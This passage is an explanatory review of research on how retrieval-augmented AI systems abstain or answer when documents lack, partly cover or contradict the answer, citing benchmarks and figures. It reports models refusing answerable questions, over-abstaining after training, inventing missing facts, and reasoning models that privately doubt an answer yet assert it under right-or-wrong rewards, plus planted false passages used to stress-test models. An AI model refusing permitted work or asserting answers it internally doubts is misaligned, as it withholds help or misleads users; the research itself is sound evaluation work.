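Peng and colleagues also found that more restrictive prompts made systems reject more unanswerable requests, but often reduced accuracy on answerable questions. On TriviaQA, one such prompt increased acceptable responses to unanswerable requests from 53.2% to 84.3% without reducing accuracy on answerable questions. On MuSiQue, the same prompt increased acceptable responses from 61.7% to 85.8%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The strictest prompt increased acceptable responses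 on MuSiQue to 88.0%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell to 16.0%.

A tester can also start from an answerable question and make it unanswerable by changing the question or its passages. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed and colleagues wrote 176 instructions for doing this, in six categories: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion or prediction that facts cannot settle. For example, the level of detail is wrong when a question asks for a city's average income and the passage gives two people's salaries.

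Each category has three intensities. At low intensity the defect is slight, and a competent model should resolve it and answer. At medium and high intensity, the model should refuse and give the right reason. The low-intensity cases test whether a model refuses too readily.

Finally, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, made harder questions that require several pieces of information. Their program works in five steps:

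1. It extracts topics from the document collection.
2. It gathers recent news and scientific articles on those topics.
3. It groups two to six passages, at least one of them from an outside article, and a language model writes questions that draw on the whole group.
4. It searches the original collection with each question and discards the question if the top ten passages can answer it.
5. It discards questions that need fewer steps than intended or fail checks such as whether the answer is correct and unique.

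The last step matters because many supposedly multi-step questions have a shortcut. For example, if a question is about the hotel limit at the company's newest office, and the documents give a limit for only one office, a model can answer without finding out which office is newest. Liu and colleagues measured what share of its score a model keeps when it cannot properly connect the passages. Models kept up to 96.7% on MultiHop-RAG, an earlier multi-step dataset, and at most 23.6% on Liu and colleagues' dataset.

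They also used UAEval4RAG's method to make simpler out-of-database questions from the same two collections, and compared how often systems responded acceptably to these and to the multi-step questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded acceptably to 48% of the simpler questions and 23% of the multi-step ones, GPT-4o to 67% and 24%, and GPT-5 to 28% of both. Systems did worse on questions with more steps. Many of the questions combined facts inside the collection with facts outside it, and each response was scored as a whole, so some of the failures may have been useful partial answers.

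The four methods suit different purposes, and each can produce a wrong label in its own way:

| Method | Applied to the hotel question | How the label can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the source (Foo and colleagues) | Delete the paragraph with the five-night limit | Another document repeats the limit |
| Ask about outside material (Peng and colleagues) | Ask about a city's new hotel tax, reported in the news | The collection covers the tax, but the search missed it |
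| Alter question or text (Muhamed and colleagues) | Change "five nights" to "a limited number of nights" | Another sentence still reveals the number |
| Combine several facts (Liu and colleagues) | Ask for the limit at an office that only a news article mentions | The same limit applies to every office |

For a company testing its own assistant, the best starting point is to remove the documents that contain the answer, because the same question can then be tested with and without them. Questions about things the company never documented are a useful addition, since employees will ask those too.

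### Detecting a defect and naming it

The altered cases in *RefusalBench* test whether a model notices that something is wrong and whether it can identify what it is. Ordinary abstention scores do not separate these two skills. Muhamed and colleagues made one set of 1,600 cases with a single Wikipedia passage each and another of 1,506 cases with ten passages each. Four models wrote the alterations, and all four had to approve each case. This was a sensible precaution because, on the single-passage set, models approved 91.0% of their own alterations but 82.1% of one another's.

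The researchers tested more than 30 model variants. The leading ones were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus from Anthropic, DeepSeek-R1, and Amazon's Nova Pro and Nova Premier. They added open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 1.5 and OLMo-2 families to study the effect of model size. All of these models are now at least a year old.

A refusal counted as correct only if the model gave the right reason out of six. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best result on single passages, 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% on ten passages, where DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%. These figures differ from abstention rates. A model that declined because information was missing, when the problem was actually a contradiction, scored zero for that case even though it gave the user no wrong answer.

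On single passages, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases that called for refusal, but it named the right reason 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the cases it should have answered. Those were low-intensity cases, where the text had slight defects, so the figure can't be taken as GPT-4o's refusal rate on ordinary questions.

Missing information was the easiest defect for models to identify, and the wrong level of detail was the hardest. Models also defaulted to "missing information" as the reason for other problems. This mislabeling matters little if an assistant only has to avoid wrong answers, but it matters more if the reason determines what happens next. An ambiguous question calls for a clarifying question, a contradiction for a report of both sides, and missing information for a referral to someone who might have it.

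Larger models were not reliably better at refusing. Refusal accuracy roughly tripled from the 8-billion- to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but stayed below 17% for every size of Qwen 1.5. Training made a clearer difference than size. At every size, OLMo-2 models that had also learned from pairs of better and worse responses refused more accurately than versions trained only on example responses.

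### Questions that the documents cover in part

Real questions often have several parts, and the documents may answer only some of them. An employee might ask about hotel nights, meals and travel insurance in one message, when the policy addresses only the first two. Joren and colleagues would label this context insufficient, but a complete refusal would withhold the answers about hotel nights and meals.

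*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a small pilot study that used five questions, each with three parts, on topics such as immigration and university admission. Each question was paired with six different sets of reference material. Three sets covered one part each, a different part in each set, while two covered two parts and one covered all three. This made 30 cases, with 50 covered and 40 uncovered parts. Each model answered every case five times, and each part was graded separately.

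Some of the material was designed to make an unsupported conclusion easy to draw. In one case, it stated that visa applicants must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to care, but not what the payment covered. A model could easily infer that "healthcare is then free for all of you", which the material did not support.

Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, first with the material alone and then with one added sentence instructing the model to answer only from the material and to point out any part of the question that the material did not cover.

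| Error | Claude Haiku 4.5, without and with the sentence | Llama 3.1 8B, without and with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim on an uncovered part | 71% → 0% | 90% → 6% |
| Unsupported addition to a covered part | 25% → 2% | 26% → 8% |
| No answer to a covered part | 0% → 0% | 1% → 7% |

The high rates without the instruction therefore reflect these models' default behavior and are little evidence of what they can do. The instruction had no downside for Claude Haiku in this test, but Llama began to withhold some answers that it should have given.

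Prompts that encourage partial answers can also encourage unsupported ones. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition for conversational RAG systems, reports a prompt revision that encouraged the model to be as helpful as possible and share partial information. The combined score on 96 test questions then fell from 0.757 to 0.648, mainly because the model abstained less on unanswerable questions. Mohammadi's sentence avoids this by asking the model to state what information is missing for each part.

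The errors that remained after the instruction were mostly exaggerations. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5", about an English test, became "the score needed is 6.5". Such changes are hard to grade. When Mohammadi replaced the automatic judge with a stronger model, the measured rate of unsupported additions under the instruction rose from 2% to 17% for Claude Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama. The study had only 30 cases, all written by one person, so it is better evidence for grading parts separately than for any exact error rate.

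### Faults that spoil a test

The most damaging fault in such a test is leaving the answer elsewhere in the knowledge base. Suppose a tester deletes the hotel paragraph from the travel policy, but a guide for new employees also mentions the five-night limit. The test will then mark an assistant wrong for finding the guide and correctly answering "five nights".

KnowOrNot's filters reduce this risk by discarding similar pairs, but similarity is only an indirect sign that one pair answers another's question. UAEval4RAG and Liu and colleagues check retrieved passages directly, but they can still miss an answer that the search ranks too low, and a system with a better search may then find it. A tester should therefore search the remaining documents in several ways, including for the removed answer itself ("five nights", "5 nights"), and read the closest matches. The tester should also read every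 response in which the assistant gives the removed answer with a citation, since the citation may lead to the surviving copy.

Altering a passage can also leave traces of the original answer. Setiawan's program checked that the answer no longer appeared in any edited passage, but in a manual review of 200 edits, some passages still held clues. One edit replaced the football coach Don Shula's name with another and left "Shula" at the start of the next sentence.

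A model can also answer from what it learned in training. Liu and colleagues found that systems correctly answered 26–39% of the simpler out-of-database questions and 12–19% of the multi-step ones, although the collection supposedly lacked the answers. These questions are still valid if the system is told to answer only from the documents, and *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) explicitly counts such correct answers as failures. But they make it harder to tell what the test measures, because a failure could mean that the model ignored the instruction or that it misread a passage.

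*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) requires that models be unable to answer a test question from parametric knowledge alone, but able to answer it when given the right passages. A run without documents checks the first requirement, and a run with hand-picked passages checks the second. Replacing real names with invented ones, as in *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), also helps prevent models from answering from training knowledge.

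A test can also contain cues that reveal which questions are unanswerable. The training data in the RaguTeam competition included questions with no retrieved passages, and the team's worked example for these cases showed the model declining to answer. A system can learn to decline whenever it receives no passages, without judging whether any text is sufficient. Passages on unrelated topics are almost as strong a cue. *Knowing Before Answering* avoids both problems by supplying five documents in every condition and using a keyword search to choose distracting documents that resemble the question.

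Wording can also reveal which questions are unanswerable. If every unanswerable question comes from this month's news and every answerable one from an old handbook, a model could separate them by subject. Clumsy edits also help a model tell them apart. In 13% of the edits that Setiawan reviewed, the replacement made no sense, such as a brewery replacing the Dutch Empire in a passage about a war. When Setiawan left these out, the models answered slightly more of the misleading cases, which suggests that the bad edits had been easier to notice.

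A tester can check for such clues by giving a model only the questions and asking it to predict which ones the test labels unanswerable. If half the questions are labelled unanswerable and the model is right clearly more than 50% of the time, the wording contains clues. Using each question as both an answerable and an unanswerable item removes this problem. The tester then only has to keep the number, length and topic of the passages similar between the two versions.

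Quality checks can bias a test by removing difficult questions. For one dataset in Setiawan's test, models had scored 22.6 percentage points higher on the questions kept after editing than on those removed. Testers should therefore report how many questions each filter removed.

Published cases also lose value because later models may have trained on them. Muhamed and colleagues recommend generating new cases for each round of testing and give a formula for how many are needed. For the average score to fall within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, a round needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent cases. For a margin of five percentage points and a probability of 95%, that is 738 cases. Several alterations of the same question are not independent, so the 1,600 single-passage cases in *RefusalBench*, which come from only 100 original questions, provide less certainty than 1,600 independent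 cases would.

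## How further searching and longer reasoning change abstention

In most of the experiments so far, a model received one fixed set of passages and then replied. Many assistants can search again when the first passages look insufficient, and many models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Both tend to improve answers to answerable questions, but they can make a model less likely to abstain when it lacks an answer.

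### Questions about things newer than the documents

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur and colleagues let models search a genuine but old collection, 2,642 pages of the Minecraft wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025. They drew 700 answerable questions from these pages and 300 unanswerable ones from pages that first appeared after that date. They tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations.

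In one unanswerable question, a player riding across the plains asks how many armor points copper horse armor would provide. The answer is four, but the wiki had no page on the item until July 2025. The old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Three models replied in three different ways:

- Gemma 4 31B, after one search, abstained. It replied that the passages didn't contain the answer and that it would need to know whether copper horse armor exists.
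- Qwen3 32B, after one search and some reasoning, denied the premise. It called the armor "not a recognized item in the game", gave its value as zero and offered the figure for golden horse armor instead.
- Llama 3.3 70B, without documents, invented a value of eight. With retrieved passages, it abstained.

The old pages don't justify denying the question's premise. A list of four kinds of horse armor rules out a fifth kind today only if the list was complete and nothing has changed since. A player who already owns the item would spot the mistake, but a program that uses the reply as input might not.

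The prompt did not warn models that the game might contain items newer than their knowledge. Thakur and colleagues have not tested whether such a warning would reduce premise denials, but a company could easily try one by stating in the prompt when its documents were last complete.

### More searching, fewer abstentions

Each model answered the questions without documents, with one search that returned five passages, and with repeated search. In the last condition, the model read the five passages and judged whether they were sufficient. If not, it wrote follow-up queries, for up to two more rounds. In every condition, the prompt told the model to refuse if it lacked the answer. The average results for the unanswerable questions were:

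| Response | No documents | One search | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Attempted answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |

One search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations and significantly lowered it in none. Compared with one search, repeated search significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 configurations and raised it in none. The extra rounds lowered correct abstention by ten points and raised accuracy on the answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

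One of these failures involved the Sulfur Cube, a creature that the old pages don't mention. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained from listing its types. After further searches, it found a page about the Magma Cube, claimed that this creature was sometimes called a Sulfur Cube, and listed three sizes. The Sulfur Cube actually has twelve types.

Part of the decline may come from giving the model more text. Across 11 models, correct abstention averaged 56.8% with five passages from one search, 51.7% with ten, and 44.9% with repeated search. Repeated search also changes the queries and adds a step in which the model judges the passages, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

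Improving a single search had a similar but smaller effect. Thakur and colleagues had a model rewrite each question as three short queries and then used a reranker to choose the best five passages. Average correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 49.8%, while accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4%. Few differences were statistically significant for any one model, so the main evidence is that correct abstention fell in all 12 models tested. Keyword search alone produced the most abstention, 59.4%, but the lowest accuracy, about 66%.

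Better searches may reduce abstention because they return passages that look more relevant, even when none contains the answer. Another experiment fits this explanation. The opening scenario of each question often leads the search to familiar pages, such as those on horses. Removing the scenarios raised abstention in all ten models tested, from 50.9% to 57.4% on average. But it also shortened the question that the model read, so the passages may not have caused the increase.

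A developer who adds a reranker or a second round of search should therefore rerun the unanswerable questions too.

### A study in which search lowered abstention

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found that search made models abstain less than they did without documents. Half of the 1,188 test questions are unanswerable, for one of three reasons. Nobody knows the answer ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), the question has a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or it leaves out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar topic and length.

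Nine models answered all the questions with and without access to a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The models decided whether to search, up to ten times per question. On average, search raised answer accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered abstention accuracy from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report these as relative changes, a 24.0% improvement and a 12.8% reduction.

The typical effect is smaller than seven points. The nine models' individual abstention scores without search average 53.6% rather than 54.7%, so the average fall is 5.9 points. Well over half of that comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose score fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' scores fell by 2.5 points on average, though Kimi-K2's rose slightly.

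Search led some models into clear errors. Asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini without search answered that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named two lizards, the Australian and Chinese water dragons, and described them as animals that could eat the rat. Across all models, abstention fell from 69.6% to 60.7% on questions with false premises, from 65.0% to 60.4% on those with unknown answers, and from 27.7% to 22.0% on those with missing details.

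The study also measures what each correct response costs. Costs are in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes:

cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

Tokens per correctness is the total cost of all questions divided by the number of correct responses, including correct abstentions. The cost weights tokens written, tokens read and searches by typical prices for a model and a search service, so a company would need to substitute its own weights. For example, a reply with 200 tokens written, 1,200 tokens read and one search costs 1,000. If every reply costs that much and half are correct, tokens per correctness is 2,000.

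On average, search doubled the cost per correct response, from 382 to 765. When Xie and colleagues raised the limit for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, from three rounds of search to nineteen, its cost per correct response rose from 4,661 to 9,120, while the share of all questions it handled correctly slipped from 60.9% to 60.1%. Its abstention accuracy was 52.3% without search and 46.3% with the nineteen-round limit.

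### Why the two results differ

Both studies found that further searching reduces abstention. They disagree about whether a model with search abstains more than one without documents. Their tests differ in several ways:

| | Thakur and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions | About items newer than the documents | Unknown answer, false premise or missing detail |
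| Collection | One game's wiki | Wikipedia |
| First search | Automatic | Only if the model chooses |
| Prompt asks for refusal when the answer is missing | Yes | Only in a later experiment |
| Premise denial | Counts as a failure | Can count as abstention |
| Abstention without search | 17.1% | 53.6% |
| Abstention with search | 56.4% | 47.7% |

The treatment of premise denials does not explain the disagreement. When Thakur and colleagues recalculated their results with premise denials counted as abstentions, one search still raised the average from 49.5% to 70.2%, with a significant increase in 32 of 40 configurations. Under this broader definition, the two studies' scores without search are only about four points apart, which also makes it less likely that Xie and colleagues' models had less room to improve.

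Repeated search can explain only part of the difference. In the Minecraft test, searching repeatedly reduced the benefit of retrieval, but models still abstained far more often than they did without documents. Some of Xie and colleagues' models also replied often without searching, which would make any effect of retrieval smaller in their averages.

The choice of collection probably matters less. Xie and colleagues tested six models with the current Wikipedia, a 2018 copy, a noisy collection of other web pages and live web search, and average abstention stayed between 46.5% and 50.2%. Both studies used only broad collections, so they don't show whether a small, specialised one helps models detect missing information.

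The prompts may also have contributed to the lower abstention with search. When Xie and colleagues told the six searching models that a question might be unanswerable, abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2%. They did not give the same instruction to models without search, so it is unclear whether search would still have lowered abstention if both groups had received it.

The most plausible explanation is that the two teams asked different types of question, although neither tested this by running the other's questions. A model can recognize from the question alone that nobody has won the 2030 World Cup or that tigers don't lay eggs, so documents add little and may distract it. But the question about copper horse armor doesn't show that the item is newer than the model's training data. Passages that list every other kind of horse armor make it easier to recognize that copper is missing.

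Abstention seems to depend on what the retrieved passages contain. In Xie and colleagues' test, models abstained 89–99% of the time when every document retrieved for a question contained signs that the question was unanswerable, compared with 16–20% when none did. The two groups contain different questions, so the documents may not have caused the difference. Adding ten artificial documents with such signs per question raised abstention by only 3.6 points, possibly because searches rarely ranked them highly.

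### When the search tool reports a miss

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when a search tool reports that it found nothing reliable instead of returning its closest passages. They used a Wikipedia index, hid the passages that answered each question, and let models search up to eight times.

With the ordinary tool, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on an average of 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. Replacing the retrieved passages with a message that the tool had found no reliable results, and that the index might lack the information, raised the average to 83.7%. A prompt instruction to reply "unknown" without supporting evidence raised it only to 32.3%. For the two models that received the usual passages with a low-confidence warning above them, abstention rose by at most 5.4 points.

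The message barely changed how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained, from 1.4% of questions with the ordinary tool to 3.2% with the message. They often answered from parametric knowledge, and were right on 39% of the questions although no passage supported the answer. Another 43% of their responses were scored as wrong, but this is an upper estimate because exact-word scoring missed some correct answers. The prompt instruction worked better for these two models, raising abstention to 17.3%.

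The researchers had hidden the answers themselves, so the tool in this experiment did not have to detect misses, whereas a real tool must. In tests with Qwen3-8B, a detector based on search scores reported a miss on 16% of the unanswerable questions from one dataset and 37% from another. A language model that checked the passages reported a miss on 61% and 71%, but it wrongly reported one on 28% and 36% of the answerable questions. A tester who wants to use such messages should measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

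### Longer reasoning

In experiments without retrieval, models mostly abstained less when they reasoned more, although more reasoning could help a model notice that information is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one question, a dog is prescribed 5 mg of medicine per kilogram, and the model has to say how much to give without being told the dog's weight. A good response would ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it.

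To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning usually helps, and they often invented the missing information. Both are open models from the DeepSeek R1 and s1 families and are more than a year old, so the size of the drop may differ in current models.

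Longer reasoning improved these models' accuracy, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, were mixed. Xie and colleagues found that o4-mini with search had an abstention accuracy of 46.6% at low reasoning effort and 45.4% at high effort, a difference of only about seven questions.

The reasoning text often expressed doubt before the model gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable but not abstain in their answer. A test that grades only the final response users see would correctly count these cases as failures. Developers could still use the doubts in the reasoning to find cases to review.

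Training may be one reason for this behavior. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes the usual reward for search agents as one point when the final answer matches the reference and zero otherwise. Abstaining on an ordinary question earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might earn a point. Search-R1, a model trained with this kind of reward, abstained on less than 1% of the unanswerable questions in Chandradevan and colleagues' test, even when the tool reported that it had found nothing.

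Training a model to abstain can make it abstain too often. In the Minecraft test, a three-billion-parameter model trained to answer only from documents abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before that training, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The test allowed answers from parametric knowledge, which makes this training look worse than it would under a documents-only rule.

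For the 13 Minecraft models that can switch reasoning on and off, the effect of reasoning depended on whether they had documents. Without documents, reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in eight models and raised it in none. The average fall was 14 percentage points. Just over half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and the rest became attempted answers.

With one search, longer reasoning lowered correct abstention by an average of only 0.9 points, but the effect varied widely between models. Correct abstention rose by an average of 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and fell by the same amount in the other seven. Qwen3 8B, for example, improved from 35.0% to 63.4%, while Gemma 4 31B declined from 83.3% to 65.0%. A company should therefore test its chosen model with the reasoning setting it will use, rather than assume that more reasoning is safer or riskier.

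### Whether premise denial counts as abstention

The apparent effect of reasoning on abstention depends partly on scoring. In the Minecraft test, reasoning without documents lowers the average abstention rate when premise denials aren't counted as abstentions. When they are counted, the average rises by 1.9 points, with significant increases in five models and decreases in three. Reasoning often changed how these models declined, from admitting ignorance to claiming that the item didn't exist.

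This makes it harder to treat the Minecraft result as confirmation of *AbstentionBench*. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or points out what makes a question unanswerable. Their definition is closer to the broader Minecraft score, under which the average decline disappears. The two studies also use different questions and models.

Whether premise denials count as abstentions can change which model looks better. With one search, Command A correctly abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. Counting premise denials raises these figures to 72.0% and 73.9%. The Qwen3.5 increase is larger because those models often denied that new items existed. Newer models also score significantly better, but only under this broader definition.

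A model should deny a false premise, such as that tigers lay eggs, and a test shouldn't penalise it for doing so. In the Minecraft test, however, the items exist and the old pages give no grounds for denying it. Each test case should therefore state whether the permitted sources show that the premise is false. A premise denial should pass only if they do, and not if they merely fail to mention something.

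Graders also need a rule for responses that both abstain and deny the question's premise, such as "The documents don't contain the answer, because copper horse armor does not exist." Thakur and colleagues count these as premise denials. Their automatic judge matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 responses, and most of the annotators' disagreements involved this mixed form. Testers who record abstentions, premise denials and attempted answers separately can calculate both versions of the score without regrading the responses.

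## Documents that contradict each other

If the finance handbook gives a limit of five hotel nights and the staff intranet gives seven, an assistant that replies "five" may have chosen the handbook, or it may have ignored both documents and answered from what it learned in training. The reply is the same either way, so a test of contradictory documents has to rule out the model's own knowledge as the source of the answer.

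### Conflict with the model's own knowledge

*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a false document makes a model give up a correct answer. The researchers first asked fifteen systems questions without documents and recorded which questions each system answered correctly. They then supplied a passage in which one statement was altered to support a wrong answer. For example, when the correct answer was "Tomb Raider", the altered passage supported "Uncharted".

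Each system answered under two instructions. The strict one made the documents the main source of truth even when they looked mistaken, and the soft one let the model overrule them. On general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, this share of previously correct answers switched to the planted one:

| Systems | Strict | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Seven models offered as online services, including GPT-5.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
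| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 37.6% |

The higher figures under the strict instruction are expected, since a documents-only rule calls for the planted answer. The soft column is more worrying because the soft instruction allowed GPT-5.6 to override the passage, yet it still gave up about one correct answer in twelve. The strict instruction also brought no benefit when the passages were accurate, as the average accuracy of the seven online models differed by only 0.1 points between the two instructions.

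Parametric knowledge can also distort a test in which two documents disagree. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale et al., 2024) tested five models on questions to which Wikipedia passages give contradictory answers. Without any passages, the models gave at least one of the two answers to between 37.5% and 60.4% of the questions. If a model that can do this then receives both passages and gives only one answer, a tester can't tell whether it compared them.

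Testers can identify these questions by running the model without documents. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) avoids them by asking about fictional people, buildings and organisations, which no model could have learned about in training.

### Five categories of disagreement

Search results can differ for several reasons, and each calls for a different reply. Cattan and colleagues sort the possibilities into five categories in their test set, CONFLICTS:

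| Category | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? (one source gives 10 April 1912, another April 1912) | A direct answer, without added doubt |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? (it depends on the city) | One answer that combines the sources, not a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | A neutral summary of the different positions |
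| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? (sources give 35, 37 and 38) | The latest figure; may mention older ones |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? (one source gives the date of the last episode) | The correct date, ignoring the false one |

The set contains 458 questions from existing datasets, with an average of 9.2 web results for each. Two annotators with expertise in linguistics labelled every question independently and then settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. The annotators read sections of the full pages because search snippets can suggest conflicts that don't exist. For example, snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" give 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the articles show that these are dates of different events in the company's history.

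The annotators found no conflict in 161 cases, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions in 115 and outdated information in 62. They found only five cases of misinformation, probably because search engines rank unreliable pages low. Cattan and colleagues merged these five with the outdated cases when they reported results by category, so CONFLICTS offers almost no evidence on how models handle false information. The proportions also don't measure how often search results conflict in practice, because the researchers chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts.

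The main score is the share of responses of the expected kind. The results below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) with reasoning on. The model answered in three setups: with a plain prompt, after predicting the category itself, and after the researchers gave it the correct category.

| Category | Plain prompt | Predicts category first | Receives correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
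| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

The automatic judge used to produce these figures matched human judgments on 89 of 100 responses. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may have scored responses in its own style too highly.

Ordinary measures of accuracy and source support would not have revealed the failure on conflicting opinions. With the plain prompt, the model included the right answer in 90.8% of the cases that had one, and its sources supported 96.2% of its factual sentences. A response can score well on both measures and still be the wrong kind of response. For example, one reply to the *Prison Break* question gave the correct premiere date and then a false one, each with a citation, as if both were true.

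Cattan and colleagues read 40 of the failed responses. On disputed questions, the model gave only one viewpoint or heavily favoured one. When the sources agreed, or when some were merely out of date, it often expressed needless doubt or listed several possible answers. A model that hedges on everything would score well on a test set made up only of contradictions, so the set should also include questions on which the documents agree.

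The gain from predicting the category first suggests that the model could write a balanced summary but often failed to notice that one was needed. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to write out a judgment of each document, name one of the same five categories, and only then answer or refuse. They measured how well each model refused on 736 new cases when the documents could not support an answer. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and unnecessary refusals. The untrained models scored at most 0.429, and the trained ones scored at least 0.826. With a very short prompt, models trained only on final answers did worse on every measure than those trained to write out the steps. However, some training examples came from the same published source as the 128 refusal cases in the test, so the models may partly have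 learned to recognize that source's unanswerable questions.

### Whether to refuse, report both sides or choose

Researchers differ on how to score a system's response to contradictory documents. Muhamed and colleagues count refusal as correct. Hou and colleagues require the system to give both answers and say that they conflict, without favoring either. Sun and colleagues require only the currently correct answer. A reply of "five according to the handbook, seven according to the intranet" would meet Hou and colleagues' standard but not Sun and colleagues'.

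Much of this dispute comes from differences between the test cases. Sun and colleagues write their conflict questions so that one document supersedes the other, which gives the system a reason to choose one. Hou and colleagues use Wikipedia passages and treat them as equally trustworthy, so preferring either would be arbitrary. The two sides really disagree only about contradictions that nothing in the documents resolves, where one side wants the system to refuse to answer and the other wants it to report the contradiction.

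The argument for refusing is that an unresolved contradiction gives the system no grounds for a definite answer. Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context supports this, since it counts contradictory passages as insufficient. Refusal also protects a user who might read the first figure and stop. The objection is that refusal withholds useful information. An employee who receives a bare refusal doesn't learn that two official pages disagree, and so can't ask the travel desk about it. Mishra and colleagues likewise argue that a system that refuses whenever sources disagree is no better than one that ignores the disagreement, because careful wording often makes an answer possible.

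Reporting both sides can mislead readers when one side is wrong. If a later notice corrects a typing error on the intranet page, presenting five and seven as equal alternatives makes a settled matter look open. Choosing one answer is then more helpful, but only if the documents contain the reason for the choice. If they don't, a model can match the answer key only by guessing.

Four facts decide which response is right in a given case: what each document covers, when it applied, who had the authority to write it, and whether anyone could settle the disagreement. For the hotel question, they work out as follows:

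| What the documents show | Right response |
|---|---|
| Five nights applies in London and seven in Singapore | Both limits, each with its office |
| The intranet page states that it replaced the handbook's limit last month | Seven nights |
| The intranet page states that the handbook decides travel rules | Five nights |
| Both pages are official and current, and cover the same staff | Both limits with their sources, and whom to ask |
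| The same, but a payment program will use the reply as a number | No number; pass the case to a person |

A system should first check whether two documents apply to the same case, since limits for two different offices don't contradict each other. If the documents do conflict, the newer one may have less authority. For example, a colleague's chat message from yesterday is newer than January's travel policy but can't change it. The company has to decide which kinds of document take precedence and record that decision where the system can read it, because a model can't work out from the wording alone that the handbook outranks the intranet.

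If someone can settle a disagreement between documents, the reply should say who. For example, when a company's documents give two different hotel limits, someone there knows the correct one, so a reply that gives both figures is incomplete unless it also names that person or team. A fair summary is a complete answer when sources disagree about whether fasting helps people with diabetes, because there is nobody the user could ask to settle the question.

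### How to plant a contradiction

*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* plants contradictions by adding near-duplicate documents. A language model read an existing document and wrote a new version for another location, with specific facts changed. The new version could be a different type of document, such as a chat conversation that updates a customer record. A model then received both documents and wrote a question that required working out which one superseded the other. Twenty of the 500 questions are about such conflicts.

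GPT-5.4 answered them with three different search methods:

| Search method | Required documents found | Correct answers on conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword (BM25) | 82.5% | 18 of 20 |
| Agent that explores the files with shell commands | 72.5% | 16 of 20 |
| Embedding | 55.0% | 12 of 20 |

The model answers correctly more often when the search finds a larger share of the documents. It probably handled most contradictions well when it had both versions, and failed mainly when the search missed the newer one. A tester could check this directly by giving the model hand-picked documents.

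An agent wrote the 20 questions about missing information by reading a group of related documents and asking for something just outside what they covered. GPT-5.4 recognised that the information was missing in all 20 with every search method, far better than most of the models in the earlier experiments. But a perfect score on 20 questions is compatible with a true success rate of about 83%, and GPT-5.4 also graded the answers.

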